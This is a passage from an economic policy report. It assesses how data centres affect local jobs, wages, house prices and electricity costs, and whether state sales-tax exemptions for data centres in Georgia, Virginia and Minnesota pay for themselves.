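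The Tax Foundation, which supports expensing, replies that companies' low tax payments reflect the timing of their deductions. Two Democratic senators, Mark Warner and Ron Wyden, have proposed denying the write-off to AI data centres. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, a Tax Foundation paper by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, estimates that Warner's version would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036, or $18.2 billion after allowing for slower growth. It would raise more than $6 billion in each of the first four years and lose money from 2034, as companies claimed the postponed deductions.

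On these numbers, growth would recover about 39% of the write-off's ten-year cost, compared with 6.3% for the 2017 law. Part of the gap arises because companies pay most of the postponed tax within the decade, while the additional growth continues. The estimate assumes that AI data-centre investment grows by 20.5% a year until 2030 and then gradually returns to its 2027 share of technology spending. If the boom lasted longer, companies would keep postponing tax, and denying the write-off would raise revenue for longer.

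Lautz and colleagues also warn that the senators' proposals could push data centres abroad, but they estimate that Warner's bill would shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run. The Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* also finds modest effects from the 2025 law. It estimates that the permanent write-off for all industries, together with the law's more generous treatment of research and interest, would raise investment by 1.5% and GDP by 0.3% in 2035.

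## What data centres do to local jobs and incomes

Studies of factories are only an indirect guide to data centres, which employ far fewer people for the same investment. Skinner (2026), in *How many jobs do data centers create?*, reports that hyperscale sites often need thousands of workers during construction but employ between a few dozen and a few hundred once they open.

Those figures count only people who work at the site. Four research teams have compared US counties with and without data centres to try to measure the net effect, which includes jobs gained and lost at other local businesses.

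As with factories, the main difficulty in measuring the effects of data centres is that companies tend to choose places that are already doing well. Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, studied 93 counties that got their first large data centre between 2008 and 2024. From 2003 to 2007, before any of them had one, private employment grew by 13.6% in those counties and by 7.8% in counties that never got one. The host counties were also typically about eight times as large.

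### Net jobs in Texas

Texas publishes a list of the data centres registered for its tax exemption, with dates. In *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, Hicks matched this list to quarterly employment records for all 254 Texas counties from 2000 to 2024.

Hicks used the same method as the factory studies, difference-in-differences, which compares changes rather than levels. It is reliable only if counties with and without data centres would otherwise have grown at the same rate, so he tested whether they did before the data centres opened.

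He found no statistically significant gain in information jobs, a broad category that covers data centres, telephone companies, publishers and film studios. The estimate was slightly below zero. He estimated a gain of 153 jobs per opening in data processing, which includes most data-centre staff, and 46 in a narrower group of computing companies, but neither estimate was statistically significant.

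The one clear gain was in non-residential construction, where each opening added about 195 jobs at companies that build offices, warehouses and similar buildings. Hicks set aside his estimates for construction as a whole and for home building because employment trends in the two groups of counties had already differed. Total employment had the same problem. He then tracked employment for two years before and after each opening and again found no net growth.

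Jobs at the narrow group of computing companies did increase around the time a data centre opened. Since employment in the information industry as a whole didn't rise, Hicks concludes that losses elsewhere in the industry cancelled out the new jobs. Some people may be doing the same work as before under a different industry code. Nationally, data processing has gained 256,000 jobs since 2010, while wired telephone carriers have lost 294,000.

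Hicks's evidence is too imprecise to support his conclusion that the net effect is zero. The largest Texas counties have tens of thousands of information workers, and that number can easily change by more than a data centre's entire staff in a single quarter, so a real gain of 50 or 100 jobs would be almost impossible to detect. The results are much stronger evidence against a gain of several thousand.

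In *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, a journal article on the same 254 counties, Hicks, Boyce and colleagues (2026) also found a negligible long-term effect. Information and professional employment rose briefly before a site began operating, and construction briefly grew faster. Neither large nor small data centres attracted a cluster of technology companies. Hicks and his colleagues suggest that this is because AI training can take place far from the people who use the results. That can be only part of the reason, since most of the years they studied came before the boom in AI training sites. They describe the state's incentives, which they expect to cost $9 billion by 2030, as an inefficient way to create local jobs.

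### Larger estimates for metropolitan counties

National data are more favourable. Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, compared counties before and after their first data centre opened with similar counties that had none.

| Outcome | First three years | Longer term |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +0.9% | +3.5% |
| Wages | +1.1% | +5% |
| Business establishments | +1% | +4.7% |

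Household income also rose by 1.9% and building permits by 16.1%. Almost all the gain in jobs was in metropolitan counties, where employment rose by 4.1% and wages by 5.5%. In less populated counties, the effects on employment and wages were negligible. Georgia Tech, where Yue and Zeng work, adds in its account of the research, *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, that unemployment fell slightly in those counties.

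Yue and Zeng's explanation is that a data centre needs contractors, engineers, equipment suppliers and professional services, which a metropolitan county already has. A rural county has to bring many of them in from outside, so the money spent on them leaves the county. This fits two of their other results. Counties that attracted several data centres within five years of the first gained more in total, and sites run by major technology companies raised wages more than sites run by smaller firms did.

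But this does not easily explain the size of the metropolitan effect. In a county with 200,000 jobs, a 4.1% increase is 8,200 jobs. Georgia Tech notes that a data centre often has fewer than 100 permanent workers, so to produce that increase, each of them would have to support more than 80 other jobs. Construction and later data centres could account for some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

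The estimated effect is larger in metropolitan counties than in rural ones, although a direct effect should be easier to see where there are fewer existing jobs. A hundred new jobs would be 1% of employment in a county with 10,000 jobs but only 0.05% in one with 200,000. One possible reason for the pattern is that data-centre companies chose metropolitan counties that were about to grow anyway.

### Using fibre routes to separate cause from effect

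One way around this problem is to find something that draws data centres to a county but does not otherwise affect its economy. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) uses the routes of long-distance fibre-optic cables, which every data centre needs.

Companies that laid these cables often followed railway lines and other continuous corridors, because buying access to many separate plots of land is slow and expensive. The economists therefore identified places where the terrain had made long-distance routes cheap to build, as well as the points where a data centre can connect to a cable. They multiplied each county's historical advantage by the growth of large data centres outside the United States. When the industry expands worldwide for reasons unrelated to any particular American county, the counties with the best fibre access should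 attract more of the growth.

In simplified form, the estimate is a ratio:

effect of data centres = extra job growth in well-connected counties / extra data-centre growth in well-connected counties

If counties with good fibre access gained 10 more units of data-centre activity and 2% more jobs than other counties, each unit raised the number of jobs by 0.2%. The calculation excludes data-centre growth that fibre access doesn't predict, including growth that happened because a county was booming.

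With this method, Alvarez and colleagues find that data centres increased total employment, construction employment, payrolls, income and the number of businesses. The gains in employment and the number of businesses lasted, while the effect on construction was stronger at first. Fibre access did not systematically predict how counties were doing before the modern expansion of data centres, which is what one would expect if the method works.

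The latest version of this research replaces a weaker method used in the May 2026 version. There, Alvarez and colleagues combined distance to the nearest fibre node with each county's share of the country's urban college-educated population in 1980. The second measure was doubtful because places with many graduates did well after 1995 for many reasons unrelated to data centres, including the growth of software, finance and medicine.

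In another test in the May version, the economists compared counties only with others in the same state. The table shows the estimated changes from 1995 to 2020 when a county's cumulative data-centre revenue is about 2.7 times as high (one unit on a logarithmic scale).

| Outcome | All counties | Within the same state |
|---|---|---|
| Total employment | +3.9% | +2.6%, not significant |
| Data-processing employment | +29% | +25% |
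| Construction employment | +7.1% | +0.3%, not significant |
| Business establishments | +6.2% | +6.3% |
| Tax returns filed | +5.9% | +4.2% |
| Total wages on those returns | +5.9% | +5.6% |
| Total income on those returns | +8.2% | +6.7% |

The long-run construction effect almost disappeared, so it probably reflected differences between fast-growing and slow-growing states. The result for total employment is less clear, because the estimate fell by only a third while its margin of error widened. The gains in data processing and in the number of businesses largely remained.

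Most of the growth in a county's income seems to come from having more taxpayers rather than better-paid ones. When all counties are compared, total wages and the number of tax returns both rise by 5.9%, so wages per return do not change. Within states, wages rise faster than returns, by a little over 1%.

Fibre routes are a more convincing source of variation than graduates, but they have a similar weakness. Good connections also help other online businesses, and flat land beside a railway suits warehouses as well as cables. The test on earlier years cannot detect this problem if those industries started growing at the same time as data centres. Bahar and Wright tried a comparable method, using high-voltage substations instead of fibre. They stopped relying on it to estimate the size of the effect after checks on unrelated industries suggested that the results reflected other influences.

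### From 4,400 jobs to fewer than 200

The economists Bahar and Wright got a very different answer when they changed their comparison group, which shows how much that choice matters.

The May 2026 version of the paper dates the openings of about 770 data centres, largely from the editing history of OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain. It then compares each host county with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of counties without a large data centre. The weights are chosen so that the mix matches the host's employment in the years before its first opening. If the two move together for years before the opening and then separate, the gap is the estimated effect.

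Six years after their first data centre opened, host counties had 4.2% more private employment than their synthetic controls. That was about 4,400 jobs in the median county, including 700 in construction and 500 in the information industry. Other methods gave estimates of around 5%. Average wages were 2.8% higher, and both existing workers and new hires earned more.

For the revised version, Bahar and Wright expanded the sample to about 1,500 data centres and added 52 projects that companies had announced and then cancelled. Their summary of the new results, Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, compares places where a data centre opened with places where a planned one did not. Over the first decade, employment rose by 56% in data processing and by 43% in telecommunications. Those industries are small in most counties, so the increases come to only about 100 to 200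 jobs in a typical host county. Wages did not change.

The table compares these results with a simple regression that Bahar and Wright reported in May but rejected. Like the fixed-effects model used in Georgia, the regression does not adjust for the faster growth of host counties. The 16,000-job figure is this report's calculation, which applies the 15% estimate to the same median county.

| Comparison group | Estimated effect | Jobs in a typical host county |
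|---|---|---|
| Other counties, unmatched | +15% in private employment | 16,000 |
| Mix of counties with similar past growth | +4.2% in private employment | 4,400 |
| Places where a project was cancelled | +56% in data processing, +43% in telecommunications | 100 to 200 |

The last two rows count different jobs. The 4,400 covers every private industry, while the 100 to 200 appears to cover only data processing and telecommunications. The closest figure in the May version is the gain of 500 information jobs, so the roughly comparable estimate fell by 60% to 80%. The revised summary gives no estimate for total private employment.

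Counties where a planned data centre was cancelled are a better comparison than counties matched on past growth, because a company had chosen them too. Matching on past growth does not account for what a company expects to happen in a county. Suppose a utility is about to build a large substation that will supply a data centre and two factories. A study using a synthetic control would attribute the factory jobs to the data centre. A county where the data centre was cancelled might well have gained a new substation and new factories too.

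The approach resembles the runner-up design that Greenstone and Moretti used for factories, and it has some of the same weaknesses. If a company cancels because a county lacks power, that county may also struggle to attract other employers, and the comparison would overstate the gains from data centres. A project that residents block in a prosperous suburb would bias the result the other way. With only 52 cancellations, a few unusual places could also change the results substantially, and Brookings notes that the estimates for individual years are noisy.

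Some results in the May version should already have raised doubts. Bahar and Wright put the staff of a hyperscale campus at 50 to 200 people, and the median host county had two large data centres. Even with 400 people on site, each would have had to support ten other jobs to reach 4,400. The usual estimates they cite for local multipliers are between 1.6 and 2.5. Counties with one large data centre also gained more (5.8%) than counties with several (2.5%). This could be because counties with several are larger, but it is not the pattern one would expect if data centres were driving total employment.

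### Do hyperscale sites do more for a county?

In the May version, Bahar and Wright reported that information employment rose by 43% in counties with only hyperscale sites but showed no gain in counties with only colocation sites. The increase amounted to about 290 jobs in the median hyperscale county. The difference remained when they compared counties of similar size. They suggested that a cloud company brings fibre contractors and network specialists with it, whereas the tenants of a colocation site keep their staff elsewhere.

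A week later, Bahar and Wright (2026), in *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?*, gave a different explanation. They broke the gain down by industry and found that internet publishers and search companies accounted for most of the difference between hyperscale and colocation counties. They argued that these firms move close to hyperscale sites to be near the computing they use. If the contractor theory was right, telecommunications should have grown mainly near hyperscale sites, but it grew by 46% in hyperscale counties and by 36% in colocation counties.

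This result for internet companies depends heavily on the period. In data up to 2016, employment at these companies rose by 123% in hyperscale counties and fell by 61% in colocation counties. For data centres that opened from 2017, it fell by 61% in hyperscale counties and rose by 152% in colocation counties. The later figures come from only 15 counties, and officials changed the industry definitions during the period. Even so, an effect that reverses between periods is weak support for a theory.

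Bahar and Wright later became more cautious about the information-industry estimate, calling it "the least settled of our findings" in the property magazine *Site Selection*. They added that it may partly reflect the kind of place that attracts hyperscale companies. In the revised version, data-processing employment grows in both types of county, and only hyperscale counties gain telecommunications jobs. This makes the contractor theory plausible again but contradicts the earlier finding that telecommunications employment grew in both.

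Hyperscale sites may well do more for a county, since they are usually larger and their owners buy more services directly. But the evidence isn't stable enough to justify different state tax rules for the two types based on their effects on jobs.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how they account for growth that began before a data centre arrived. Estimates generally shrink as researchers account for it more thoroughly, as Bahar and Wright's three results show. An additional calculation in the May version of Alvarez and colleagues' paper implies that having at least one data centre raised a county's employment by about 17.5% by 2020. That is close to the 15% from the regression that Bahar and Wright rejected, which suggests that the original fibre and graduate measures had not removed the effect of earlier growth.

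The studies also measure different things. Hicks estimates the effect of each additional opening. Yue and Zeng measure what happens after the first opening, including the effect of any data centres that follow. About half of Bahar and Wright's 93 counties went on to attract more, and the average host county ended up with almost five large ones, so a county should not expect a gain of 3.5% from a single project. Alvarez and colleagues use the total scale of the industry in a county, so their estimates rise with both the size and the number of data centres.

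Much of the evidence comes from years when companies were building data centres for websites, business software and cloud storage. The data in the May version of Alvarez and colleagues' research end in 2020. Bahar and Wright's employment data run to 2024, which includes only the first years of the AI boom. The biggest difference between AI data centres and earlier ones is scale. A modern hyperscale campus uses between 100 and 500 megawatts, according to Alvarez and colleagues' May version, and the largest AI sites now use more.

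Corbett (2026), in *This New Study Shows If Data Centers Are Actually Creating New Jobs*, reports that researchers at the MIT Center for Real Estate studied 1,584 data centres that opened between 2000 and 2023. After three to five years, local employment was higher by about 2.74 jobs per megawatt. At that rate, a 100-megawatt campus would add about 270 jobs and a 500-megawatt one about 1,400.

The larger number is probably too high for an AI site. A company can install far more powerful chips in the same building without hiring many more technicians, so jobs per megawatt should fall as sites grow. Most of the new jobs were in transport and warehousing or in professional services, with little effect on shops and restaurants. That mix is also odd, because a working data centre has little need for warehouses. Cheap land, good roads and plenty of power attract both data centres and warehouses,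 so part of the gain may again come from the location.

The most believable estimate for a single data centre in a typical county is a lasting gain in the low hundreds of jobs, with a larger but temporary gain in construction. This is consistent with the cancelled-project comparison and with what companies report about their own staff, and it does not conflict with the Texas results. A larger effect is possible in a metropolitan area that attracts many data centres and supplies them with contractors and engineers. None of these studies could easily confirm a small effect on total employment. The median host county in the May version of Bahar and Wright's research had about 105,000 private-sector jobs, so 150 more would be an increase of 0.14%, far less than employment changes in an ordinary year.

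Local estimates can also miss jobs that a data centre creates in neighbouring counties or takes from them. In their May version, Bahar and Wright found small gains in the counties next to the host counties and a 1.7% increase in employment across whole commuting areas. This is some evidence that host counties were not simply taking jobs from their neighbours, although it relies on the synthetic controls that Bahar and Wright replaced in the revision.

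### Wages, house prices and electricity

A data centre can raise pay even for residents who don't work there, by increasing competition for staff, but it can also raise their cost of living. Yue and Zeng find that wages rise by 5%, whereas Bahar and Wright's revised finding is no change. No change seems more likely for most counties, because a few hundred new jobs are too few to force other employers to pay more.

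The evidence on house prices is more consistent. Bahar and Wright estimated a 2% increase in the May version of their research, which was not statistically significant, and an increase of 2% to 5% in the revision. Alvarez and colleagues found sustained increases in both versions of their research, and in the May version the result held within states.

An increase of that size is hard to explain with so few jobs. A rise of 2% to 5% adds $6,000 to $15,000 to the value of a $300,000 home, or at least $300 million across a county with 50,000 such homes. By comparison, 150 jobs at $100,000 each pay $15 million a year. Property tax from the data centre may pay for better schools or lower tax rates, which make homes more valuable. Another possibility is that data centres still tend to open in places where house prices were going to rise anyway. If the effect is real, most of the local benefit goes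 to people who already own property, while tenants pay higher rents without earning more.

Estimates conflict on whether data centres raise or lower electricity prices. Yue and Zeng found that retail prices rose by about 5% after a data centre began operating. They could measure this only in counties where a utility's territory was small enough to isolate the effect, and they warn that the figure doesn't apply everywhere. In the May version of their research, Alvarez and colleagues found that data centres raised prices when they compared all counties, but the effect was almost nine-tenths smaller and no longer statistically significant when they compared counties within the same state. In the latest version, they again find a price increase, though only after some time, as well as greater use of public water supplies.

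*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), by contrast, estimates that doubling data-centre capacity lowered residential electricity prices by 3.5% at a given level of household demand, although the effect was only half as large from 2019 to 2024. A large customer can lower everyone else's bills by sharing the fixed cost of a grid with spare capacity. But if the utility has to build power stations and transmission lines to serve that customer, bills can rise, depending on how regulators divide the cost. The second situation is more common now than when most of the data centres in these studies opened.

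### From the effect of a data centre to the effect of a subsidy

Like the factory studies, all four studies measure the effect of a project, not of the subsidy behind it. If each data centre adds 150 jobs and 30% of subsidised data centres would not have come to the state without the subsidy, the subsidy adds an average of 45 jobs per data centre.

Even this may overstate the gains, because a subsidy is likely to attract projects for which the location would otherwise have been second best. A state may also use the subsidy specifically to steer data centres to poorer rural areas, which gain least if Yue and Zeng are right.

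Bahar and Wright also found that incentives were worth about 2% of total construction investment in hyperscale counties and about 62% in colocation counties. They conclude that hyperscale companies choose where to build based on power, land and fibre, and that subsidies may matter more for colocation sites, which they say create fewer jobs.

The 62% figure is probably a poor measure of how much a colocation company saves. At a sales-tax rate of 6%, an exemption equals 62% of construction investment only if companies buy about $10 of exempt goods for every dollar of construction. Construction investment may leave out the tenants' servers, which account for much of the tax saving. A company can also choose between similar sites because of a small saving, so a low percentage does not prove that an incentive has no influence. Bahar and Wright's comparison of built and cancelled projects measures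 effects on jobs, so it cannot show why companies chose their sites.

The income tax from a data centre's jobs may repay only a small part of a sales tax exemption. Suppose a data centre adds 150 jobs at $100,000 each in a state with a 5% income tax. The state collects $0.75 million a year from those workers. If the company buys $1 billion of equipment and the sales tax is 6%, the exemption costs the state $60 million. The state would need 80 years of that income tax to recover the exemption on the first set of equipment.

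If the company replaces the equipment every five years, the exemption averages $12 million a year, or 16 times the income tax. If we leave out every other tax, including property tax, the break-even formula implies that the state would recover its money only if about 94% of such projects came because of the exemption.

Using the May estimate of 4,400 jobs would change the answer. At an average wage of $60,000, those jobs would bring in $13.2 million a year in income tax, and the break-even share would fall to 48%. This assumes that a single data centre creates all 4,400 jobs and that newcomers or people previously out of work fill every one. A worker who leaves a $60,000 job for another at the same pay adds nothing to the state's income-tax revenue unless someone else takes the old job.

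## What state evaluations of data-centre tax breaks found

The county studies use employment records to look for a change after a data centre opens. State evaluators start with what companies spent, then calculate how many jobs and how much tax that spending should support. They also apply a but-for share, the proportion of the investment that would not have happened without the tax break, to estimate the effect of the tax break itself.

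### How evaluators turn spending into jobs

Most evaluators use an input-output model, which is a table of what each industry buys from every other industry. Let d be the new spending in each industry. Let A be the table, in which each entry gives the cents of one industry's local output that go into a dollar of another's. Producing d requires suppliers to produce Ad, their own suppliers to produce A²d, and so on. Total output is:

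d + Ad + A²d + … = (I − A)⁻¹ d

I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. This formula extends the local multiplier by replacing the single fraction c with a table. If evaluators add households to the table as an industry that sells labour and buys groceries, the total also includes workers' spending. Multiplying each industry's output by its jobs per dollar of output gives employment.

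The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts commissioned its 2025 evaluation from the University of Georgia, whose researchers used IMPLAN, a widely used commercial model. They estimated that companies would spend $3.3 billion on building data centres in Georgia in 2025, which produced these results:

| Effect of construction | Output | Value added | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (builders) | $3.3 billion | $1.7 billion | 15,809 |
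| Indirect (suppliers) | $1.4 billion | $0.7 billion | 4,954 |
| Induced (workers' spending) | $1.5 billion | $0.9 billion | 7,587 |
| Total | $6.2 billion | $3.4 billion | 28,350 |

Output counts some production twice, because it includes both the price of concrete and the price of the wall made with it. Value added avoids this, so it is the better measure of what the state gains. The job figures are annual, so an electrician who works on a site for two years appears in both years' totals.

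The Georgia evaluation excluded most of the cost of the servers, because they are made outside the state and Georgia gains little from their purchase beyond shipping and installation. Economists call spending that leaves a region "leakage". Servers are a data centre's largest expense, so counting their full cost as spending in Georgia would greatly exaggerate the benefits.

Running the data centres supported another 5,471 jobs, including 1,873 at the sites. The researchers then multiplied all their figures by 30%, the share of activity they attributed to the tax break.

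### Why the model gives gross effects

An input-output model assumes an unlimited supply of workers, so doubling the spending doubles the jobs and leaves wages and prices unchanged. That assumption is fair for a region with many unemployed builders. But if builders are already busy, a contractor who takes on a data centre has to hire people from other projects or turn other work away. The model's estimate includes the new jobs without subtracting those lost elsewhere.

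Virginia's builders seem to have been busy. According to *Data Centers in Virginia*, one contractor told the state's legislative auditor that data centres made up a third to a half of its current projects and nearly two-thirds of its backlog. But the construction industry can expand over time. An electricians' union in northern Virginia increased its apprentice classes from 300 to 500 people to meet the demand, and some of those apprentices may otherwise have had worse jobs or left the state.

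The but-for share does not correct for this displacement. It removes data centres that would have come anyway, but it treats every worker on the remaining ones as newly employed. If J is the model's job total, b the but-for share and s the share of those workers who would otherwise have had similar jobs in the state, the net gain is:

b × (1 − s) × J

Georgia's official figure for jobs created by the tax break is 10,146, which is 30% of the 33,821 jobs linked to data centres. If half of the workers in those 10,146 jobs would have had similar jobs anyway, the gain is about 5,100. The additional tax revenue would also fall by roughly half.

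A rough comparison with the county studies suggests that the estimate of operating jobs is realistic. Georgia had 63 active data centres, so 5,471 jobs is about 87 per site, including suppliers. The construction estimate looks less certain, because 15,809 workers across the 35 sites being built is about 450 per site, more than twice the 195 that Hicks found for each opening in Texas. Georgia's sites may be larger, and a Texas county's records would miss contractors based elsewhere.

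Some evaluators use broader economic models in which wages and prices can change, so a building boom raises costs for other employers. These models can account for displacement, but their results depend on many more assumptions.

Evaluators also have to consider what the state would have done with the money. In Georgia, the researchers used the same model to estimate the effect of collecting the $474.2 million in exempted tax and spending it on schools, health care and other services. That would support about 10,400 jobs, slightly more than the exemption does, but would add $625 million to the economy, compared with $1.25 billion from the exemption.

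This comparison overstates the exemption's cost, because the state could not have collected the whole $474.2 million. Without the exemption, at a but-for share of 30%, it would have collected about $332 million from data centres that came anyway and lost the $41.5 million that the additional ones brought in. The remaining $290 million would support about 6,400 public-service jobs. By the model's reasoning, the exemption therefore supports more jobs than spending that money on public services would, although most of the exemption's jobs last only as long as the construction.

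### Georgia's correction

Georgia's auditors first published a summary of the evaluation on 24 December 2025. The original version, reproduced in the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Finance and Taxation* (2026), credited the exemption with 28,350 construction jobs and 5,471 operations jobs. The Atlanta radio station WABE reported the findings under the headline *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*.

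Those figures were the model's gross totals, although the auditors had written that they reflected the 30% share. In January 2026 the department cut them to 8,505 and 1,641, exactly 30% of the originals. Its staff told WSB-TV (2026) that they had made a calculation error while writing the summary and that the university's study was correct.

GPB's *Error in state auditors' data center review inflated job production* (2026) pointed out that a table in the university's study still contained the old numbers. The table did not need correcting, because it was meant to show all data-centre activity in Georgia. In the model, the industry still supported 28,350 construction jobs, but the correction changed how many of them could be attributed to the exemption.

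The economic return in the revised summary is 289%, or $2.89 of value added for each dollar of net cost to the state. The uncorrected totals would have given $9.65.

The revised summary appears to contain another mistake. It gives a fiscal return of 4%, but its own figures imply about 9%. It lists $34.6 million of additional state revenue from construction and $6.9 million from operations, a total of $41.5 million, against $474.2 million of forgone tax.

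The department appears to have reached 4% by averaging two rows in the original summary, which gave a return of 7% for construction and 1% for operations. Both rows divide by the same $474.2 million, so the department should have added them. The university's full study gives no percentage, but its yearly figures imply a return of about 8 cents on the dollar over 2018 to 2030. The department's own comparison of tax breaks, *Statutory Tax Incentive Evaluations*, puts the return at 9 cents.

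To calculate the 9-cent return, the university's researchers counted all the exempted tax as a cost, as in Virginia's published returns, although they acknowledge that Georgia would never have collected some of it. The state recovered about 12.5 cents per dollar of the $332 million it actually gave up. Under the break-even formula, about 77% of the activity would have to depend on the exemption for the state to recover its money. The researchers estimate that 30% does.

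The comparison with Georgia's other business incentives is more favourable. None of the 22 with an estimated fiscal return paid for itself, and data centres came sixth:

| Georgia incentive | State revenue per dollar | Value added per dollar of net cost | Net cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing sales-tax exemption | 51 cents | $7.60 | $15,842 |
| Jobs tax credit | 41 cents | $15.49 | $6,714 |
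| Film tax credit | 21 cents | $2.70 | $24,993 |
| Data-centre exemption | 9 cents | $2.89 | $42,646 |
| Computer-equipment exemption | 4 cents | $0.84 | $120,301 |

The jobs credit did well even though researchers attributed only 11.4% of the activity at companies claiming it or a related credit to the incentives. Companies earn the credit by hiring, so even a small effect on their decisions brings a lot of payroll per dollar of credit. The two exemptions at the bottom reward equipment purchases, and most of that equipment comes from outside the state. A low but-for share therefore matters less when the subsidised activity takes place mainly inside the state.

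### Virginia's falling return

Virginia's legislative auditor, JLARC, estimated in 2019 that the state recovered 72 cents in revenue for each dollar of tax it exempted for data centres. By 2024 its estimate was 48 cents. The latest figure, which Potomac Local News reported in 2026, is 22 cents.

The number of jobs per dollar has also fallen. The 2019 review found that the exemption added an average of 7,665 jobs a year between fiscal 2010 and 2017, according to *JLARC and the Virginia Cloud*, a post on the Virginia policy blog Bacon's Rebellion. The exemption cost about $50 million a year in that period, so each $1 million supported about 150 jobs.

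| Review | Jobs per $1 million exempted | State revenue per dollar exempted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 150 | 72 cents |
| 2024 | 84 | 48 cents |
| Reported in 2026 | 29 | 22 cents |

Revenue per job rose from about $4,800 to $7,600, but the return fell because the auditor now attributes much less activity to each dollar of exempted tax.

Better records probably explain much of the first decline. Virginia used to estimate the cost of the exemption at $80 million to $100 million a year. Once data centres had to report their exempt purchases and tax savings, the estimates rose to between $412 million and $685 million, according to JLARC's *Economic Development Incentives 2024* (2024). If the earlier review had underestimated the cost, it would have overestimated the return. JLARC does not give this as the reason for the decline. Some of the increase in cost was also real, because the industry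 was growing quickly.

The second decline is harder to explain, because the reporting rules were already in place. Equipment made up about 68% of investment both in fiscal 2021 to 2023 and in fiscal 2024 and 2025, so the decline doesn't seem to come from spending on expensive AI chips, which increases the exempted tax without creating more building work. A lower but-for share or a change in the model could have caused it.

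Virginia's data-centre tax exemption now costs the state much more than it used to. It accounted for $2.7 billion of the $5.2 billion that Virginia spent on all its development incentives between fiscal 2015 and 2024, including about $1 billion in fiscal 2024 alone, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025).

### Why construction matters so much

For its 2024 study, the auditor commissioned an IMPLAN analysis of Virginia's whole data-centre industry, based on average spending in fiscal years 2021 to 2023.

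| Annual effect in Virginia | Construction | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 59,000 | 15,000 |
| Labour income | $4.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| State GDP | $6.4 billion | $2.7 billion |

Construction accounted for about 80% of the jobs but only about 20% of what companies invested. Virginia firms do much of the building work, including clearing land, erecting steel frames and installing electrical and cooling systems. As in Georgia, most of the money spent on equipment leaves the state.

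Company representatives told the auditor that a typical 250,000-square-foot data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build, with about 1,500 workers on site at peak. Once open, it employs about 50 people full time, half of them contractors. The state would need to keep attracting new projects to maintain the same economic effect.

But companies also claim the exemption on replacement servers, which involve little construction, so one of the auditor's options was to end the full exemption in 2035 and offer a partial one until 2050. Georgia's researchers also suggested that the state could narrow the list of exempt items or require more spending on activities such as construction.

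*Tax Expenditure Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025) estimated that Minnesota's exemption accounted for 50% of the state's data-centre construction in 2013 but only 24% by 2024, as building slowed and neighbouring states offered more competition. The study used much the same method as Justice and Shepherd's study for Georgia.

In 2013, additional construction added $253 million to Minnesota's economy, while the data-centre tax exemption cost the state $44 million in revenue. The amount added by construction had fallen to about $2 million by 2018 and to zero by 2022. The exemption still cost the state $98 million in 2022, mainly because qualifying companies can claim it for 20 years.

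From 2011 to 2024, the exemption added 98 cents to Minnesota's economy for each dollar of net cost. Justice and Shepherd estimate that spending the money on public services would have added $1.19. For Georgia from 2018 to 2030, the figures are $2.86 for the exemption and $1.32 for public services, but they are based on the assumption that companies will keep starting new data centres until 2030. If construction slowed as it did in Minnesota, Georgia's return would fall too.

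Minnesota's revenue figures should be read with caution. They imply a fiscal return of about 18 cents per dollar over the period, twice Georgia's. But data-centre operations in 2024 were estimated to produce $8.9 million in state tax from $12.4 million of additional value added, a ratio of 72%, compared with about 3% in Georgia. Either Minnesota's tax estimate is much too high or its value-added estimate is much too low.

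### How $6 of income can leave the state with a loss

*Data Centers in Virginia* compares the exemption with the state's average incentive:

| | Data-centre exemption | Average Virginia incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs per $1 million | 84 | 58 |
| Income per dollar | $6 | $5 |
| State GDP per dollar | $10 | $9 |
| State revenue per dollar | 48 cents | 41 cents |

The state's fiscal return depends on how much of this income it collects as tax:

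revenue per exempted dollar = income per exempted dollar × state tax per dollar of income

Virginia collects about 8 cents of tax per dollar of income (48 cents divided by $6). It would have to collect nearly 17 cents to recover each dollar of tax it exempts. The two results are therefore consistent, and a large gain in income does not mean the state recovers the tax it gave up.

The auditor concludes that the exemption does not pay for itself if one counts only the state's share of the cost and revenue. This is surprising because the auditor's 2019 review estimated that 90% of the investment would not have come to Virginia without the exemption. On that estimate, the state would have collected only 10 cents of each exempted dollar if it had not offered the exemption. If the 48-cent estimate still uses the 90% figure, the state gives up 10 cents and recovers 48, a gain of 38 cents per exempted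 dollar.

A share of 30% would reverse the result. For each exempted dollar, the revenue attributable to the exemption would fall to 16 cents and the state would give up 70 cents, a net loss of 54 cents. Income would fall from $6 to $2.

The next table shows the other evaluations with the same correction. The final column is the revenue the exemption brought in minus the tax companies would have paid anyway.

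| Evaluation | Tax exempted | But-for share | Jobs | Fiscal return | Net effect per exempted dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2024 | $683 million (fiscal 2023) | 90%, if unchanged since 2019 | 84 per $1 million | 48 cents | +38 cents |
| Georgia, 2022 | $80 million (one hypothetical site) | 90% | 7,300 during construction, before the but-for share | 24 cents | +14 cents |
| Georgia, 2025 | $474 million (fiscal 2025) | 30% | 10,146 | 9 cents | −61 cents |
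| Minnesota, 2025 | $69 million (2024) | 24% | 677 permanent by 2022 | 21 cents | −55 cents |
| Washington, urban counties, 2026 | $42 million (2023 to 2026) | No estimate | 53 permanent | No estimate | Unknown |

The job figures are not comparable because some include jobs at suppliers or temporary construction work and others do not. Georgia's 2022 evaluation is only illustrative. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts had no tax records to work from, so it reported results for a hypothetical data centre that cost $800 million to build. Its estimate of $80 million in tax equals the state's 4% rate on $2 billion of purchases, so it presumably covers servers as well as the building.

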